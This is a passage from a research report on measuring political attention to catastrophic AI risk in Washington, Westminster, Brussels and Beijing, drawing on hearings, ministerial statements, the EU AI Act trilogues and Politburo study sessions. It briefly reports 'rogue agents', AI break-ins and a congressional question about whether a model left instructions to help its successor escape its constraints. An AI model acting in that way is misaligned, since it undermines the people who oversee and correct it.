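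Even after the break-ins, some AI hearings were not about danger. On 1 December a House subcommittee held one on "How Artificial Intelligence Is Improving American Lives and Advancing Discovery" (House Science Committee, *Research and Technology Subcommittee Hearing*, 2026). Another, due on 10 December, will cover frontier AI and readiness for "a major incident", according to the House Homeland Security Committee's announcement, *Not If, But When*. That incident is more likely to be an attack on infrastructure than a loss of control, although AI agents could be involved in both. Three of the four witnesses come from cybersecurity companies or an industry coalition, and one of those three is again from Dragos.

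### Attention in Washington outside the hearing room

Congressional recesses create gaps in the hearing record that don't reflect a lack of interest. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, noted that the Senate was in recess until 14 September while news of rogue agents came out almost weekly. Hawley's hearing took place 16 days after senators returned. A monthly count of Senate hearings would suggest no concern in August and a burst at the end of September, though senators may have been worried throughout.

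Members of the minority party can't call an official hearing on their own, so their attention tends to appear in letters. In August, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. They also wanted the heads of AI companies to testify under oath, which only the Republican Speaker could arrange (Stanciuc, *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline*, 2026). Senators from both parties sent separate requests for information (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI*, 2026). Such letters take even less effort than hearings, so they should count for less, but leaving them out would make the minority party look indifferent.

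Bills also take little effort to introduce. By early September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence. Any member of Congress can introduce a bill, and most never reach a vote, so an introduced bill is better evidence of its sponsor's attention than of Congress's.

Closed meetings are harder to account for. Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, was one of the planned speakers at Sanders's private briefing for senators, so those who attended could have learned a good deal about the break-in two weeks before Painter testified in public. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had held "dozens of meetings in recent weeks" with members of both parties. OpenAI had an interest in looking cooperative, and a meeting with a lobbyist isn't the same as an expert briefing. Even so, one public hearing was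 clearly a small part of what went on that month. Ogles also mentioned round tables and briefings with the leading AI laboratories, which a count of hearings would leave out.

Like some other committees, the House Intelligence Committee works mostly in secret, so the best public evidence of its attention is what it chooses to publish. In September 2026, International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* described a committee report that warned of a disaster akin to 9/11 if the country failed to imagine the threats from AI and other new technologies. The warning is strong, but it covers several technologies and doesn't show how many hours members spent on AI.

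The president can act without a hearing. Two days before the June hearing, Donald Trump signed an executive order. Ogles said it directed three departments to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities and a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to advanced models. The test results will not be made public, although the order itself is. On 29 September, the day before Hawley's hearing, Trump and the Speaker, Mike Johnson, met AI executives privately. The executives signed safety commitments that Trump called "morally binding". This meeting ranks far above a subcommittee hearing by authority level, the rank of the person behind a signal, but it left much less of a record.

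Counts of executive action also don't show the direction of policy. Stanford HAI attributes 28 of the 58 federal AI regulations in 2025 to the Executive Office of the President. That year Trump also revoked Joe Biden's order requiring developers of advanced models to report to the government. Revoking an order takes attention, so a count should include it. But it would be wrong to count the revocation as effort against catastrophic risk, because it removed one of the few federal rules aimed at the most capable models. Coders need a separate column to record whether each action adds to efforts to reduce the risk, takes away from them or does neither.

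### What British ministers commit themselves to

The rules of the House of Commons reserve 20 days a session for subjects chosen by opposition parties, 35 for subjects chosen by backbenchers and 13 Fridays for backbenchers' own bills. Government business comes first on nearly all other days. By the convention of collective responsibility, each minister speaks for the whole government, so other departments usually check important announcements beforehand. A minister's statement therefore commits more people than a backbencher's, and a government with a majority can usually act on it.

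The form of the minister's words matters too:

| Form | Who starts it | Time in the chamber | Can members respond at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oral statement | The minister | Often about an hour | Yes |
| Written statement | The minister | None | No |
| Urgent question | Any MP, if the Speaker agrees | Often most of an hour | Yes |
| Oral answer | An MP whose question comes up on the department's day | A few minutes | Yes, briefly |
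| Written answer | Any MP or peer | None | No |
| Debate | The government, the opposition or backbenchers | From half an hour to a full day | Yes |

An oral statement is useful evidence of political attention because it takes up a minister's time and exposes the minister to hostile questions. Urgent questions show what other people have forced the government to discuss, since the government doesn't choose the subject. Counts of written questions are the easiest to inflate, because MPs table tens of thousands a year and one determined member can produce dozens on a favourite subject.

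In September 2026, Narayan chose to address the summer's incidents in a written statement. A minister made the same statement in the House of Lords under a separate reference number, so a search of the whole Parliament returns two results for one decision. Four of the statement's 15 paragraphs describe the incidents and assess their severity, while only one sentence is about the prospect of AI capabilities outpacing the techniques for controlling them. Narayan also wrote that existing security practices and comprehensive monitoring would "almost certainly" have prevented the incidents, so quoting only his warning would make the statement seem less reassuring than it is.

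The spending he listed is a better guide to priorities than the adjectives he used. Of the £415 million total, £115 million, or about 28%, was for two programmes aimed specifically at dangers from AI, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents with AI agents. He did not say how that money would be divided between them. The rest was not specific to dangers from AI, with £210 million for the cyber security of public services and £90 million for resilience in the wider economy.

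On 28 September another minister answered a question about superintelligence (Goldsmith and Wood, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, had asked what discussions the government was having with other countries about an international regulatory approach to the dangers of "superintelligent artificial intelligence". Lord Wood, replying for the Foreign Office, mentioned "serious risks" and described how the AI Security Institute shares information with its counterparts abroad. He also said that Britain chairs an international network on measuring and evaluating advanced AI. He did not use the word "superintelligence" or name any discussions about regulating it.

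A keyword search would count this exchange as a government record on superintelligence because the word appears in the question. Coders should treat the question and the answer as separate texts. Goldsmith's question is evidence of one peer's attention, while Wood's answer is evidence that the government pays attention to risks from advanced AI and that it preferred not to discuss superintelligence on those terms.

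More than 70 MPs and peers, about 5% of the two Houses, asked Andy Burnham that September to back the MP Alex Sobel's proposed ban on superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Sobel's proposal is the British counterpart of the bill by Sanders and Casar and has much the same weakness, since a backbencher's bill rarely becomes law unless the government gives it parliamentary time. The refusal still signals attention, because someone in government had to consider the proposal and settle on a position.

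Ministers also speak outside Parliament. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) set out the government's approach at Imperial College London on 12 October. The speech is on the official website, but a search of the parliamentary record won't find it, and MPs could not question him about it at the time.

### The promised frontier AI bill

In the King's Speech of July 2024, the new Labour government said it would seek legislation to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. The speech is one of the strongest British signals of political attention, because the government writes it and the monarch reads it to Parliament only about once a year.

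More than two years later, Parliament had passed no such law. In the September statement, Narayan mentioned a bill on cyber security but none on frontier AI. Wood told Goldsmith that Britain was committed to a "context-based" approach, in which existing regulators deal with most AI systems where people use them. That approach is reasonable for a medical tool or a credit check but does little about a model that causes harm inside the laboratory before anyone uses it.

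*Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026 by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade select committee, has a chapter on ten gaps in British policy. The missing measures include a legal right to examine models, controls on training and on AI that companies use internally, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous system. Seven of the committee's eleven members belonged to the governing party, which makes the report more telling than a speech from the opposition, which has a standing reason to find fault. The government normally replies to such reports within about two months, and its reply will have to accept or reject each recommendation.

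A count would include the 2024 promise as a strong signal but not the failure to act on it, because governments rarely announce that they have dropped a bill. Counting only what ministers say would even make Britain look steadily more attentive, since the speeches and statements continued. One remedy is to keep a list of dated promises and check each year whether a bill has appeared, whether ministers still mention it and whether anything has replaced it. A promise that ministers no longer mention could then count for less over time, though how quickly is a matter of judgement.

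### Following one rule through a trilogue

Before a trilogue, the Parliament and the Council each adopt a public mandate, the position from which their negotiators start. Negotiators then work from a table with four columns. The first three hold the Commission's proposal and the two mandates, and the fourth holds any compromise reached so far. During negotiations, outsiders usually depend on leaks to see the fourth column. In *De Capitani v Parliament* (2018), the EU's General Court rejected a general presumption that this column should stay secret, but a formal request for access can still take so long that the talks end before the applicant gets an answer.

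The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models show why the closed stage matters. A general-purpose model is one that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. The Act places extra duties on developers whose models carry "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause serious harm on a large scale. That category did not exist when the Commission made its proposal:

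| Stage | Public at the time? | Rules for general-purpose AI |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | Yes | None specific to it |
| Council mandate, December 2022 | Yes | Some of the duties for high-risk systems, with details left for later |
| Parliament mandate, June 2023 | Yes | Developers of "foundation models" must identify and reduce foreseeable risks to safety, rights, democracy and the environment |
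| Trilogues, June to December 2023 | No, apart from leaks and briefings | A stricter tier for the most powerful models takes shape |
| Final Act, June 2024 | Yes | Extra duties for models with systemic risk |

Neither the Parliament's nor the Council's mandate contained a separate class of models with systemic risk. Someone who read only these opening positions would conclude that the Parliament was moderately interested in powerful models and the Council less so. The final Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Most of the attention that produced this class came during the stage of the negotiations with the least public documentation.

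The dates of the mandates explain part of the difference between the Council and the Parliament. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, less than a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Parliament voted six months later, when many governments were discussing ChatGPT. It would be unfair to conclude from the mandates alone that the Council was less concerned, because a mandate records an institution's position on one day, and negotiations can continue for a year or more afterwards.

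Leaks revealed some of what happened next. In November 2023 journalists obtained a joint paper in which France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. All three governments were clearly paying attention to the subject, and they argued for weaker rules. If the paper had stayed private, the public record would have shown only the compromise that December. Another leak in January 2024 made the nearly 900-page comparison table public, weeks after the deal but before the Parliament's final vote. Leaks are selective because the people behind them usually want to influence the result, so the lack of a leaked paper from another government is very weak evidence of its views.

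"Systemic risk" in the EU's AI Act is broader than catastrophic risk and covers serious harm to public health, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The clearest language on catastrophe is in a recital, one of the 180 introductory paragraphs that explain the law but create no duties of their own. That recital mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, problems of control, and models that copy themselves. The chapter on general-purpose models has six of the Act's 113 articles, about 5%. As a measure of attention, that share would understate the political effort involved, because these articles were among the last and hardest to settle.

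A voluntary code of practice then explained what the duties mean. Stanford HAI lists the code's publication on 10 July 2025 and the start of the legal duties on 2 August among the year's main AI policy events. The code's chapter on safety and security names four systemic risks that developers should always consider: loss of control, mass-casualty weapons, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A search limited to legislation would miss the code and find only the Act's more general wording.

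### Reopening the Act, and the Commission president's address

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The main change was a delay to the rules for high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or credit. The proposal would also have given the Commission's AI Office more power to supervise products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The Parliament and the Council began their talks from a text that did not change the definition of systemic risk or the duties attached to it, which are the part of the Act closest to catastrophic risk.

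The amendment can therefore mislead anyone who counts documents. It set off a new round of committee meetings, mandates and trilogues, all filed under "AI Act", so a search would show a surge of European attention to AI regulation. Very little of it would be about catastrophe unless one of the institutions added the subject in its own mandate. A researcher should compare the amendments article by article and count only changes to the systemic-risk rules. The Commission may have left those rules alone because it was satisfied with them, or because it didn't want to restart the argument of 2023.

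Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, spoke about the danger much more directly in her State of the Union address on 16 September 2026. She warned of hacking "on a level we never thought possible" and of growing danger from models that improve themselves. She called on Europe to "pace the frontier". *What Von der Leyen's State of the Union Means* (Soares and Jahangir, 2026) reports that she also noted that the heads of the leading companies were themselves saying it was time to slow down on self-improving models. This is attention to catastrophic AI risk, or close to it, from the head of the only institution that can normally propose EU laws.

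Rudl (2026), in *„Wir wollen Künstliche Intelligenz“* ("We want artificial intelligence"), describes the speech mainly as a plan to spread AI throughout society. That account and one focused on frontier risk are both fair, because the Commission president argued for wide adoption and for caution at the frontier. The official summary, the European Commission's *State of the Union 2026* (2026), lists three AI initiatives. Two concern frontier risk: a meeting with the main laboratories about pacing development, and work with partner countries on evaluation and early warning. The third covers industrial AI in sectors from health to defence. The number of initiatives is a poor measure of emphasis, since a single meeting and a programme for several industries differ in scale.

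Von der Leyen's critics disagreed about how much her words mattered. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed her directness but said that Brussels still had no clear red lines and no answer for a system that nobody could show to be under human control. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, found it ironic that she praised guardrails while the Commission was loosening digital rules. Vranken's objection applies better to the high-risk rules than to the systemic-risk rules, which the Commission had proposed to keep. Uuk's objection is harder to answer, because von der Leyen could have announced a proposal for new law on self-improving models but instead offered a meeting with the companies that build them.

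## Reading study sessions and Party documents in China

China's Politburo publishes much less about its meetings than a congressional committee or the European Parliament does. The most regular record of what interests it comes from its study sessions, where members hear an expert lecture and the General Secretary speaks on the same topic. The state news agency, Xinhua, usually releases only about a page of text on each session, a day or so later.

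### Two hours of meeting, one page of text

A collective study session lasts about two hours. One or more speakers lecture for the first 80 minutes and often finish with recommendations. Members then ask questions and discuss the topic for half an hour, and the General Secretary closes with about ten minutes of remarks. This description comes from the online encyclopedia entry *Collective study session*, which relies on "Who Briefs Xi Jinping?", an October 2024 Asia Society study.

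Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the readout of the Politburo's latest session on AI in *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Most of the readout covers Xi Jinping's own speech. Only two sentences cover the lecture and the discussion, which took up about 110 of the 120 minutes. They name the lecturer and report that he made suggestions, that members listened studiously and that a discussion followed, but they include nothing the other members said.

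Members' questions in a study session may be as revealing as those in a congressional hearing, but nobody outside the room can read them, which seriously limits any comparison of the two.

CSET adds that the Politburo always invites at least one outside expert. But the official list of sessions, People's Daily Online's *二十届中央政治局集体学习* ("Collective study by the 20th Central Committee's Politburo"), shows that in four of 24 sessions there was no lecturer and members spoke about the subject themselves. Those four dealt with the Party congress, Xi's political thought and general economic strategy, and their purpose was probably to show agreement.

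### Why the topic is a signal

Regular Politburo study sessions began under Hu Jintao, who became General Secretary in 2002. *CCP Politburo Collective Study Sessions* (2021), a brief from the National University of Singapore, counted 144 sessions by October 2020 and noted that lower levels of the Party and government run similar programmes. Its executive summary argues that under Xi the sessions have become less a collective learning exercise and more a venue for "policy signalling or political charade".

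Paul Triolo of the Asia Society takes a milder view in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, a collection of comments by specialists. He thinks experts do inform the leaders, and that Xi also uses the sessions to tell industry and the bureaucracy what he wants. This disagreement matters less for measuring attention than it seems to, because even a charade takes up two hours of the time of the two dozen people who run the country. But if the Singapore brief is right, the choice of topic shows what Xi wants officials to work on and is weaker evidence that the leaders were unsure about something and wanted to learn.

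Officials behave as if the topic matters. Lingua Sinica's *Directing AI* reports that within about a week of the April 2025 study session on AI, leaders in Zhejiang, Jilin and Shandong had called special meetings to carry out Xi's instructions. Such public declarations of loyalty to a new line are called *biaotai* in Chinese. Zhejiang's Party secretary promised a new computing power system and faster adoption of AI. In the passage Lingua Sinica quotes, he repeated Xi's points about development but none of those about risk.

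Researchers use the topics of Politburo study sessions to measure leaders' priorities. Jamestown Foundation's *The CCP's Shifting Priorities* sorted the 77 sessions held under Hu by subject and found 18 on economics and finance (about 23%) and only four on security and the military. Under Xi, nine sessions (12%) had covered economics and finance when the analysis appeared. A drop from 18 to nine is large enough to suggest a real change. AI is much harder to study this way because the Politburo has devoted only two published sessions to it, in October 2018 and April 2025.

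### One session on AI out of 27

The current Politburo took office in October 2022. One of its published sessions was about AI, and at least four others touched on the subject or on closely related technology:

| Session | Date | Topic | Connection with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19th | 28 February 2025 | Public safety | Xi included AI security in a list of work that needed strengthening |
| 20th | 25 April 2025 | Developing and regulating AI | The whole session |
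| 23rd | 28 November 2025 | Governing online content | Xi described AI as both a challenge and a help |
| 24th | 30 January 2026 | Industries of the future | Breakthroughs in advanced technology |
| 27th | 30 July 2026 | Modernising the armed forces | Xi called for more military use of unmanned, intelligent technology |

*High Politics in China* (2026), a summary of the year's meetings by the Indian think tank Takshashila, describes the two other sessions in 2025. In February, Xi named AI security alongside disasters, workplace accidents, food and medicines. In November, he focused mainly on what people read and post online. Asia Society's *China 5* interprets the January 2026 session as setting the tone for the new Five-Year Plan because it was the first session of the plan's opening year. None of this is clearly about catastrophic risk, so counting all five sessions would greatly overstate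 the attention to it.

Chinese state media did not obviously treat the April 2025 session on AI as one about safety either. When the Politburo studied disaster prevention in April 2026, Huanqiu's *中央政治局今年第二次集体学习,为何聚焦提高这一能力?* ("Why did the Politburo's second study session this year focus on this capability?") noted that the Politburo had held earlier sessions on *anquan* (safety or security), and cited those on energy security and public safety but not the one on AI. This is a single commentary, but it suggests that at least some people whose job is to explain the leadership's priorities saw the AI session as being about technology.

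The number of Politburo study sessions has also changed, from nine in 2023 to eight in 2024 and five in 2025, with four in the first seven months of 2026. One AI session was a fifth of the 2025 total but would have been a ninth of the 2023 total. Custom also determines the subject of some sessions. Xinhua's *习近平在中共中央政治局第二十七次集体学习时强调* (2026), the readout of the July 2026 session, notes that it took place just before the anniversary of the army's founding on 1 August. The Politburo had also studied military subjects in July 2023 and July 2024. Military subjects probably had priority for the July 2026 session, so the choice of defence does not show that the Politburo decided to pass over AI.

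### The missing 13th and 26th sessions

People's Daily Online lists the 12th session on 29 February 2024 and the 14th on 27 May, but has no entry for the 13th. The Party's numbering implies that the 13th session took place between those dates, though no official account of its topic appears to have been published.

A second gap appeared in 2026. CSIS, a Washington think tank that translates Chinese policy documents, lists the 25th session on 28 April and the 27th on 30 July, but no 26th. The official table also had no 26th session when it already included the 25th. In late November 2026, the CSIS list still ended with the 27th. The Party may still disclose the 26th, as it sometimes reveals a meeting long afterwards.

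Nothing connects either missing session with AI. Still, the gaps put limits on what anyone can say about the Politburo's agenda:

- If neither session was about AI, the share is 1 in 27, or about 4%.
- If both were, the share is 3 in 27, or about 11%.

This range reflects only the missing topics. It leaves out the separate uncertainty that comes from working with such small counts.

Xi's commission on reform conceals meetings at a similar rate. In September 2025 a Party research institute disclosed how often the commission had met, and Trivium China's *Top policymaking body goes underground* (2025) compared the figures with the public record. The commission met 29 times between the Party congresses of 2017 and 2022 and announced 27 of those meetings. It then met seven more times and announced six. In total it announced 33 of 36 meetings, or about 92%. For study sessions the figure is 25 of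 27, or about 93%.

Trivium China thinks the undisclosed meetings probably dealt with sensitive matters such as economic security. The chance that a session on, say, AI and biological weapons becomes public could therefore be far below the average of 92%.

Numbering makes gaps in the Politburo's study sessions visible. Ordinary Politburo meetings have no public numbers, so outsiders often can't tell a cancelled meeting from a secret one. No readout of a regular meeting appeared in November 2024. Bloomberg's *China Skips Politburo Readout as Investors Await Stimulus Clues* (2024) reported that the group appeared to have skipped its meeting, while Sinocism's *No mention of November Politburo meeting* said it might have met without publicity. The 17th study session took place in October and the 18th in December, so there was none in November, but it is still unclear whether a regular meeting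 took place. Bloomberg dated the previous gap to May 2023, when members held a study session on education, so the lack of a readout doesn't show that they never met.

A count of study sessions would miss some of the leaders' attention to AI, because they sometimes discuss it in ordinary meetings. In April 2023, five months after the release of ChatGPT, the Politburo called for attention to general AI and to preventing its risks, according to the readout of a meeting on the economy.

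### The AI sessions of 2018 and 2025, line by line

The two sessions on AI took place six and a half years apart, before and after the arrival of large language models. Their readouts are surprisingly alike:

| Subject | 31 October 2018 | 25 April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | A strategic technology leading a scientific and industrial revolution | The same |
| Overall aim | Healthy development | Healthy and orderly development that is beneficial, safe and fair |
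| Core technology | China should keep key technologies in its own hands | China should master advanced chips and basic software |
| Use | Combine AI with industry, public services and social governance | Upgrade old industries, create new ones and speed up research |
| Scale of the danger | "Potential risks" | "Unprecedented risks and challenges" |
| Response | Assess and prevent risks; improve laws and ethical rules | Improve laws and ethical rules; build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response |
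| Goal for safety | AI that is safe, reliable and controllable | The same |

Most of the language on safety was already in use in 2018, including the call for laws and the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable". In 2025 Xi used a stronger adjective, describing both the risks and the opportunity as unprecedented in the same sentence, and asked for three kinds of system to deal with the risks.

The specialists DigiChina consulted disagreed about how significant this was. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment thought it was Xi's most direct acknowledgement of AI safety concerns so far and a sign that regulation was imminent. Helen Toner of CSET was struck by how little had changed. She pointed out that the readout did not mention language models, agents, artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence, and that the lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was an older-school machine learning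 researcher who worked on computer vision.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, an organisation that works on AI safety in China, took a position between the two. They noted that Chinese leaders had never before described AI risks as unprecedented, and that a whole paragraph on safety was unusual for such a document, but they concluded that Xi had given the existing policy more emphasis without changing its direction. That seems the best reading of the comparison. Xi was more specific about how to handle AI risks than about what they were. He gave no example of what might go wrong, so the emergency systems could be meant for anything from a wave of deepfakes to a model that no one can shut down. Wagner and Zhou considered it plausible but unconfirmed that the session covered the most extreme risks.

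In CSET's translation, Xi's remarks after the lecture take up about 580 words, and the paragraph on risk has 74 of them, or about 13%. Much of the rest concerns research, chips, industry, data and training. The 13% happens to be close to the 12% that Andy Ogles gave to biological weapons when he opened the House hearing of June 2026, but the two figures measure different things. Ogles named a way in which AI might kill large numbers of people, while Xi's paragraph covers risks of every kind. Xi's share would be zero if a coder counted only explicit references to catastrophe.

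If the April 2025 session counts as 13% of a session instead of a whole one, AI risk takes up about 0.5% of the 25 sessions with a published topic, compared with 4% for AI as a whole. This assumes that Xi's remarks reflect what the Politburo heard in the lecture, but Zheng could have spent an hour on loss of control or never mentioned it.

### What the Party's documents add

Study sessions show what leaders discussed, while formal documents set out what officials should do about it. The most authoritative are the decisions of the Central Committee's plenums (its full meetings), followed by the Five-Year Plans. The government drafts each plan from a proposal that the Central Committee has adopted, and the legislature then approves the plan. The premier's Government Work Report ranks below both but reflects changes sooner, because a new one comes out every March.

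| Document | On controlling AI | Dangers or harms named |
|---|---|---|
| Plenum decision, July 2024 | One clause calling for a system to oversee AI safety | None |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Security assessments, laws and ethics guidelines, and risk management from development to use | Data abuse, deepfakes, privacy breaches, effects on jobs |
| Government Work Report, March 2026 | A call to improve AI governance | Effects on jobs |

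Few Chinese texts rank higher than the July 2024 decision, but it gives AI safety little emphasis. It contains more than 300 reform measures, and its clause on AI safety appears in a section on public safety, near food, medicines, biosecurity and network security. Xi used a similar grouping at the February 2025 study session.

*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (aisafetychina, 2026) is the most detailed reading of the Five-Year Plan. aisafetychina is Concordia AI's newsletter, so its judgements and those of Wagner and Zhou aren't really independent. By the newsletter's count, the plan mentions AI 30 times, or about once every three pages in a 100-page reprint. Many of the mentions concern chips, computing power, robots and the use of AI in industry.

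According to the newsletter's heading, AI safety has entered the Five-Year Plan for the first time, although the newsletter acknowledges that the previous plan briefly mentioned AI safety technology. The new plan covers the subject at greater length and in more detail, including algorithm registration, security assessments, and a framework for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Apart from separate passages on employment, its only concrete examples of risk are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. aisafetychina considers general language sensible in a text that has to last five years. That may well be right, but it leaves a coder with no evidence that the drafters had catastrophe in mind.

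The plan also includes "exploring pathways towards AGI development" in its programme for developing the technology. A keyword search might wrongly count this as attention to catastrophic risk, because people who worry about loss of control often talk about AGI. The Chinese term can also mean "general AI" in a looser sense.

In the 2024 Government Work Report, Premier Li Qiang mentioned AI briefly. In 2025 he added large models, phones and computers with AI, and robots. The 2026 report called for faster adoption of AI agents and, for the first time, for better AI governance. A count of AI mentions would rise steadily over the three years, while a count of references to catastrophic risk would probably stay at zero. "Governance" may include catastrophic risk, but it also covers content rules, privacy and support for China's position in international talks.

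### When the same phrase keeps coming back

Chinese official writing relies on set phrases, known as *tifa*. Once the leadership chooses a phrase, officials repeat it in plans, speeches and instructions, often word for word, because changing it might look like disagreement. A search for a phrase about AI safety can therefore return many documents whose shared wording comes from a single decision.

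Xi's call in April 2025 for monitoring, early warning and emergency response is a good example. It can be followed in both directions:

1. The AI ethics guidelines of 2021 and a revised national emergency plan of February 2025 already referred to similar mechanisms, as Wagner and Zhou noted.
2. Xi used the phrase at the study session on 25 April 2025, together with a four-part list of laws and regulations, policies, rules for applications, and ethical guidelines.
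3. The Central Committee's proposal for the new Five-Year Plan repeated the four-part list almost exactly in October 2025.
4. The plan itself, in March 2026, included monitoring, early warning and emergency response in language that aisafetychina found closely mirrored Xi's.

A count of documents would give five signals over five years, but the last three probably reflect a single occasion when the leadership took up the issue and then passed it down. The first step shows that ideas also travel upwards. Specialists in ministries and research institutes may have developed the idea years before someone put it into Xi's speech, in which case the speech marks when he approved their work.

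The Party then sends these texts to much lower levels of its organization. *2025年 12月组织生活学习材料汇编* (前沿交叉科学院党委, 2025), a reading pack from the Party committee of a school at the Beijing Institute of Technology, reprints the readout of the November study session on online governance, the communiqué of the October plenum and the whole proposal for the Five-Year Plan. The committee's pack for the following April, *2026 年 4 月组织生活学习材料汇编* (2026), contains the 100-page reprint of the finished plan. Party branches across China discuss similar material. Counting each pack as a new text would be the same mistake as adding up provincial documents.

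A repeated phrase is still some evidence of political attention, because space in a Five-Year Plan is scarce and the drafters could have left it out. Including it in the plan also changes what officials are obliged to do, since ministries base programmes and budgets on the plan, whereas a speech gives them only a general direction. The safest approach is to code each text for what is new compared with earlier documents and for what officials now have to do because of it. On novelty, the plan scores low for emergency response and somewhat higher for managing risks throughout an AI system's life, which Xi's readout did not mention. On obligations, it scores well above the study session.

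The same rule should apply to democracies, since British ministers also repeat agreed lines. The difference is one of degree, because British opposition parties and select committees have no reason to use the government's wording.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai and what came next

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for AI to stay under human control. This is the closest he comes to mentioning loss of control in any of the texts discussed here, and a strict coder could reasonably count it. The phrase had already appeared in the Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi launched in October 2023, but this time he said it himself, at a large international conference on AI.

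In the summary published by Beijing Review, Xi goes on in the same sentence to urge all countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which is how Chinese officials usually describe American export controls on chips, so the paragraph on safety is partly about trade. Later in the speech, he called for coordination on "development strategies, governance rules and technical standards", the same three items in the same order as at the study session of April 2025.

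How much a statement reveals about political attention also depends on its audience. A study session mainly addresses Chinese officials, who know that their superiors will check whether they responded. The Shanghai speech mainly addressed foreign governments and companies, and a leader who wants to look responsible abroad has a reason to mention human control whether or not it is a priority at home. The mention would be a stronger signal of political attention if there were evidence that officials took it as an instruction.

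The next study session, 13 days later, was the one on defence. According to Xinhua, Xi called for wider military use of unmanned, intelligent technology and for the gradual construction of an "intelligentised" military system. The readout contains nothing about keeping such systems under human control. This is a reason not to treat every mention of AI by a leader as concern about its dangers. It doesn't show that Xi had changed his mind since Shanghai, because readouts leave out so much.

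On the same day, the Politburo announced that the Central Committee's October plenum would be about the Party's discipline over its own members (Xinhua's *20th CPC Central Committee to hold fifth plenary session in October* (2026)). Judged by title, none of the plenums of July 2024, October 2025 and October 2026 was about AI. The first two still produced documents with passages on governing AI, so a researcher should search the full texts from the third before recording no mentions of AI governance.

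## Legislatures, ministries and advisers in one-party states

Below the Politburo, China's legislature, ministries and research institutes publish a great deal about AI, including laws, plans, technical guidance and essays. Some of these documents discuss weapons and loss of control more openly than Xi has, but it is hard to tell how much they commit anyone to. A document may record a decision that changes what officials or companies have to do, or it may only be advice to the people who decide. Someone may also publish an idea partly to see how others react.

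### What authoritarian legislatures do

Legislatures in one-party states almost never reject a bill that the leadership wants, so scholars long dismissed them as rubber stamps. In *Making Autocracy Work* (2016), Rory Truex compared the proposals of deputies to China's National People's Congress with surveys of public opinion. He found that deputies raised their constituents' concerns on everyday matters but avoided political reform. This arrangement, which Truex calls "representation within bounds", lets leaders learn what people want without giving anyone a platform to oppose the Party.

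Ministries also use the legislature to bargain with each other. In "Policy Coalition Building in an Authoritarian Legislature" (2020), Xiaobo Lü, Mingxing Liu and Feiyue Li studied education policy in China's national assemblies between 1983 and 2007. They argue that a weak ministry can gain leverage by finding allies among the delegates.

A Chinese deputy's proposal on AI may reflect public worry, a ministry's ambitions or an employer's interests. It shows that deputies are allowed to raise the subject, but it is weak evidence of what the top leadership thinks.

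### Delegates' proposals on AI

A delegation or a group of at least 30 deputies can submit a bill to the National People's Congress. *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* (Changhao, 2026) counts 268 such bills in 2025. The legislature's committees asked ministries for their views and summarised the answers in year-end reports, which reveal disagreements that a Politburo readout would leave out. On a proposed agricultural insurance law, for example, the finance and agriculture ministries said the time was right for one, while the financial regulator thought it was too early. The committee promised to push for farming laws in the next legislative plan, and the 2026 plan has an entry on supporting agriculture.

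Deputies have also proposed an AI law several times, but Changhao found no meaningful news of it in the 2025 reports. Regulators' response to a similar proposal, for a law on drones and other low-flying aircraft, may help explain the delay. They agreed in principle but said the industry was still changing and no other country had mature experience to draw on. In March 2026, Xu Anbiao, a member of the Standing Committee, told 环球时报 (2026) (Global Times) that legislating on AI was a problem for the whole world.

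At that month's annual meetings, aisafetychina picked out three delegates who had raised the effect of AI on cybersecurity:

- Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the security company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI could escape human control as it gained "superhuman" abilities and wider permissions.
- Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, warned of "hacker agents".
- Zong Qiang of China Telecom warned about malicious code and fake voices, and proposed a dedicated law.

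All three wanted more use of AI in cyber defence, which Qi's and Zhou's companies sell. Congress hears similar arguments from cybersecurity executives.

Only Zong is a member of the legislature. Qi and Zhou belong to the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets at the same time as the legislature but cannot pass laws. News reports often cover the two meetings as one event, so a careless coder could attribute an adviser's warning about loss of control to the legislature.

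### One entry in 60

The annual legislative plan is a better guide to the legislature's priorities, because places in it are limited and each tier implies a different degree of readiness. The plan for 2026 from 全国人大常委会 (2026), the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, contains the following:

| Tier | Entries | About AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bills already under review | 15 | 0 |
| Bills due for a first reading | 19 | 0 |
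| Preparatory projects | 26 | 1 |

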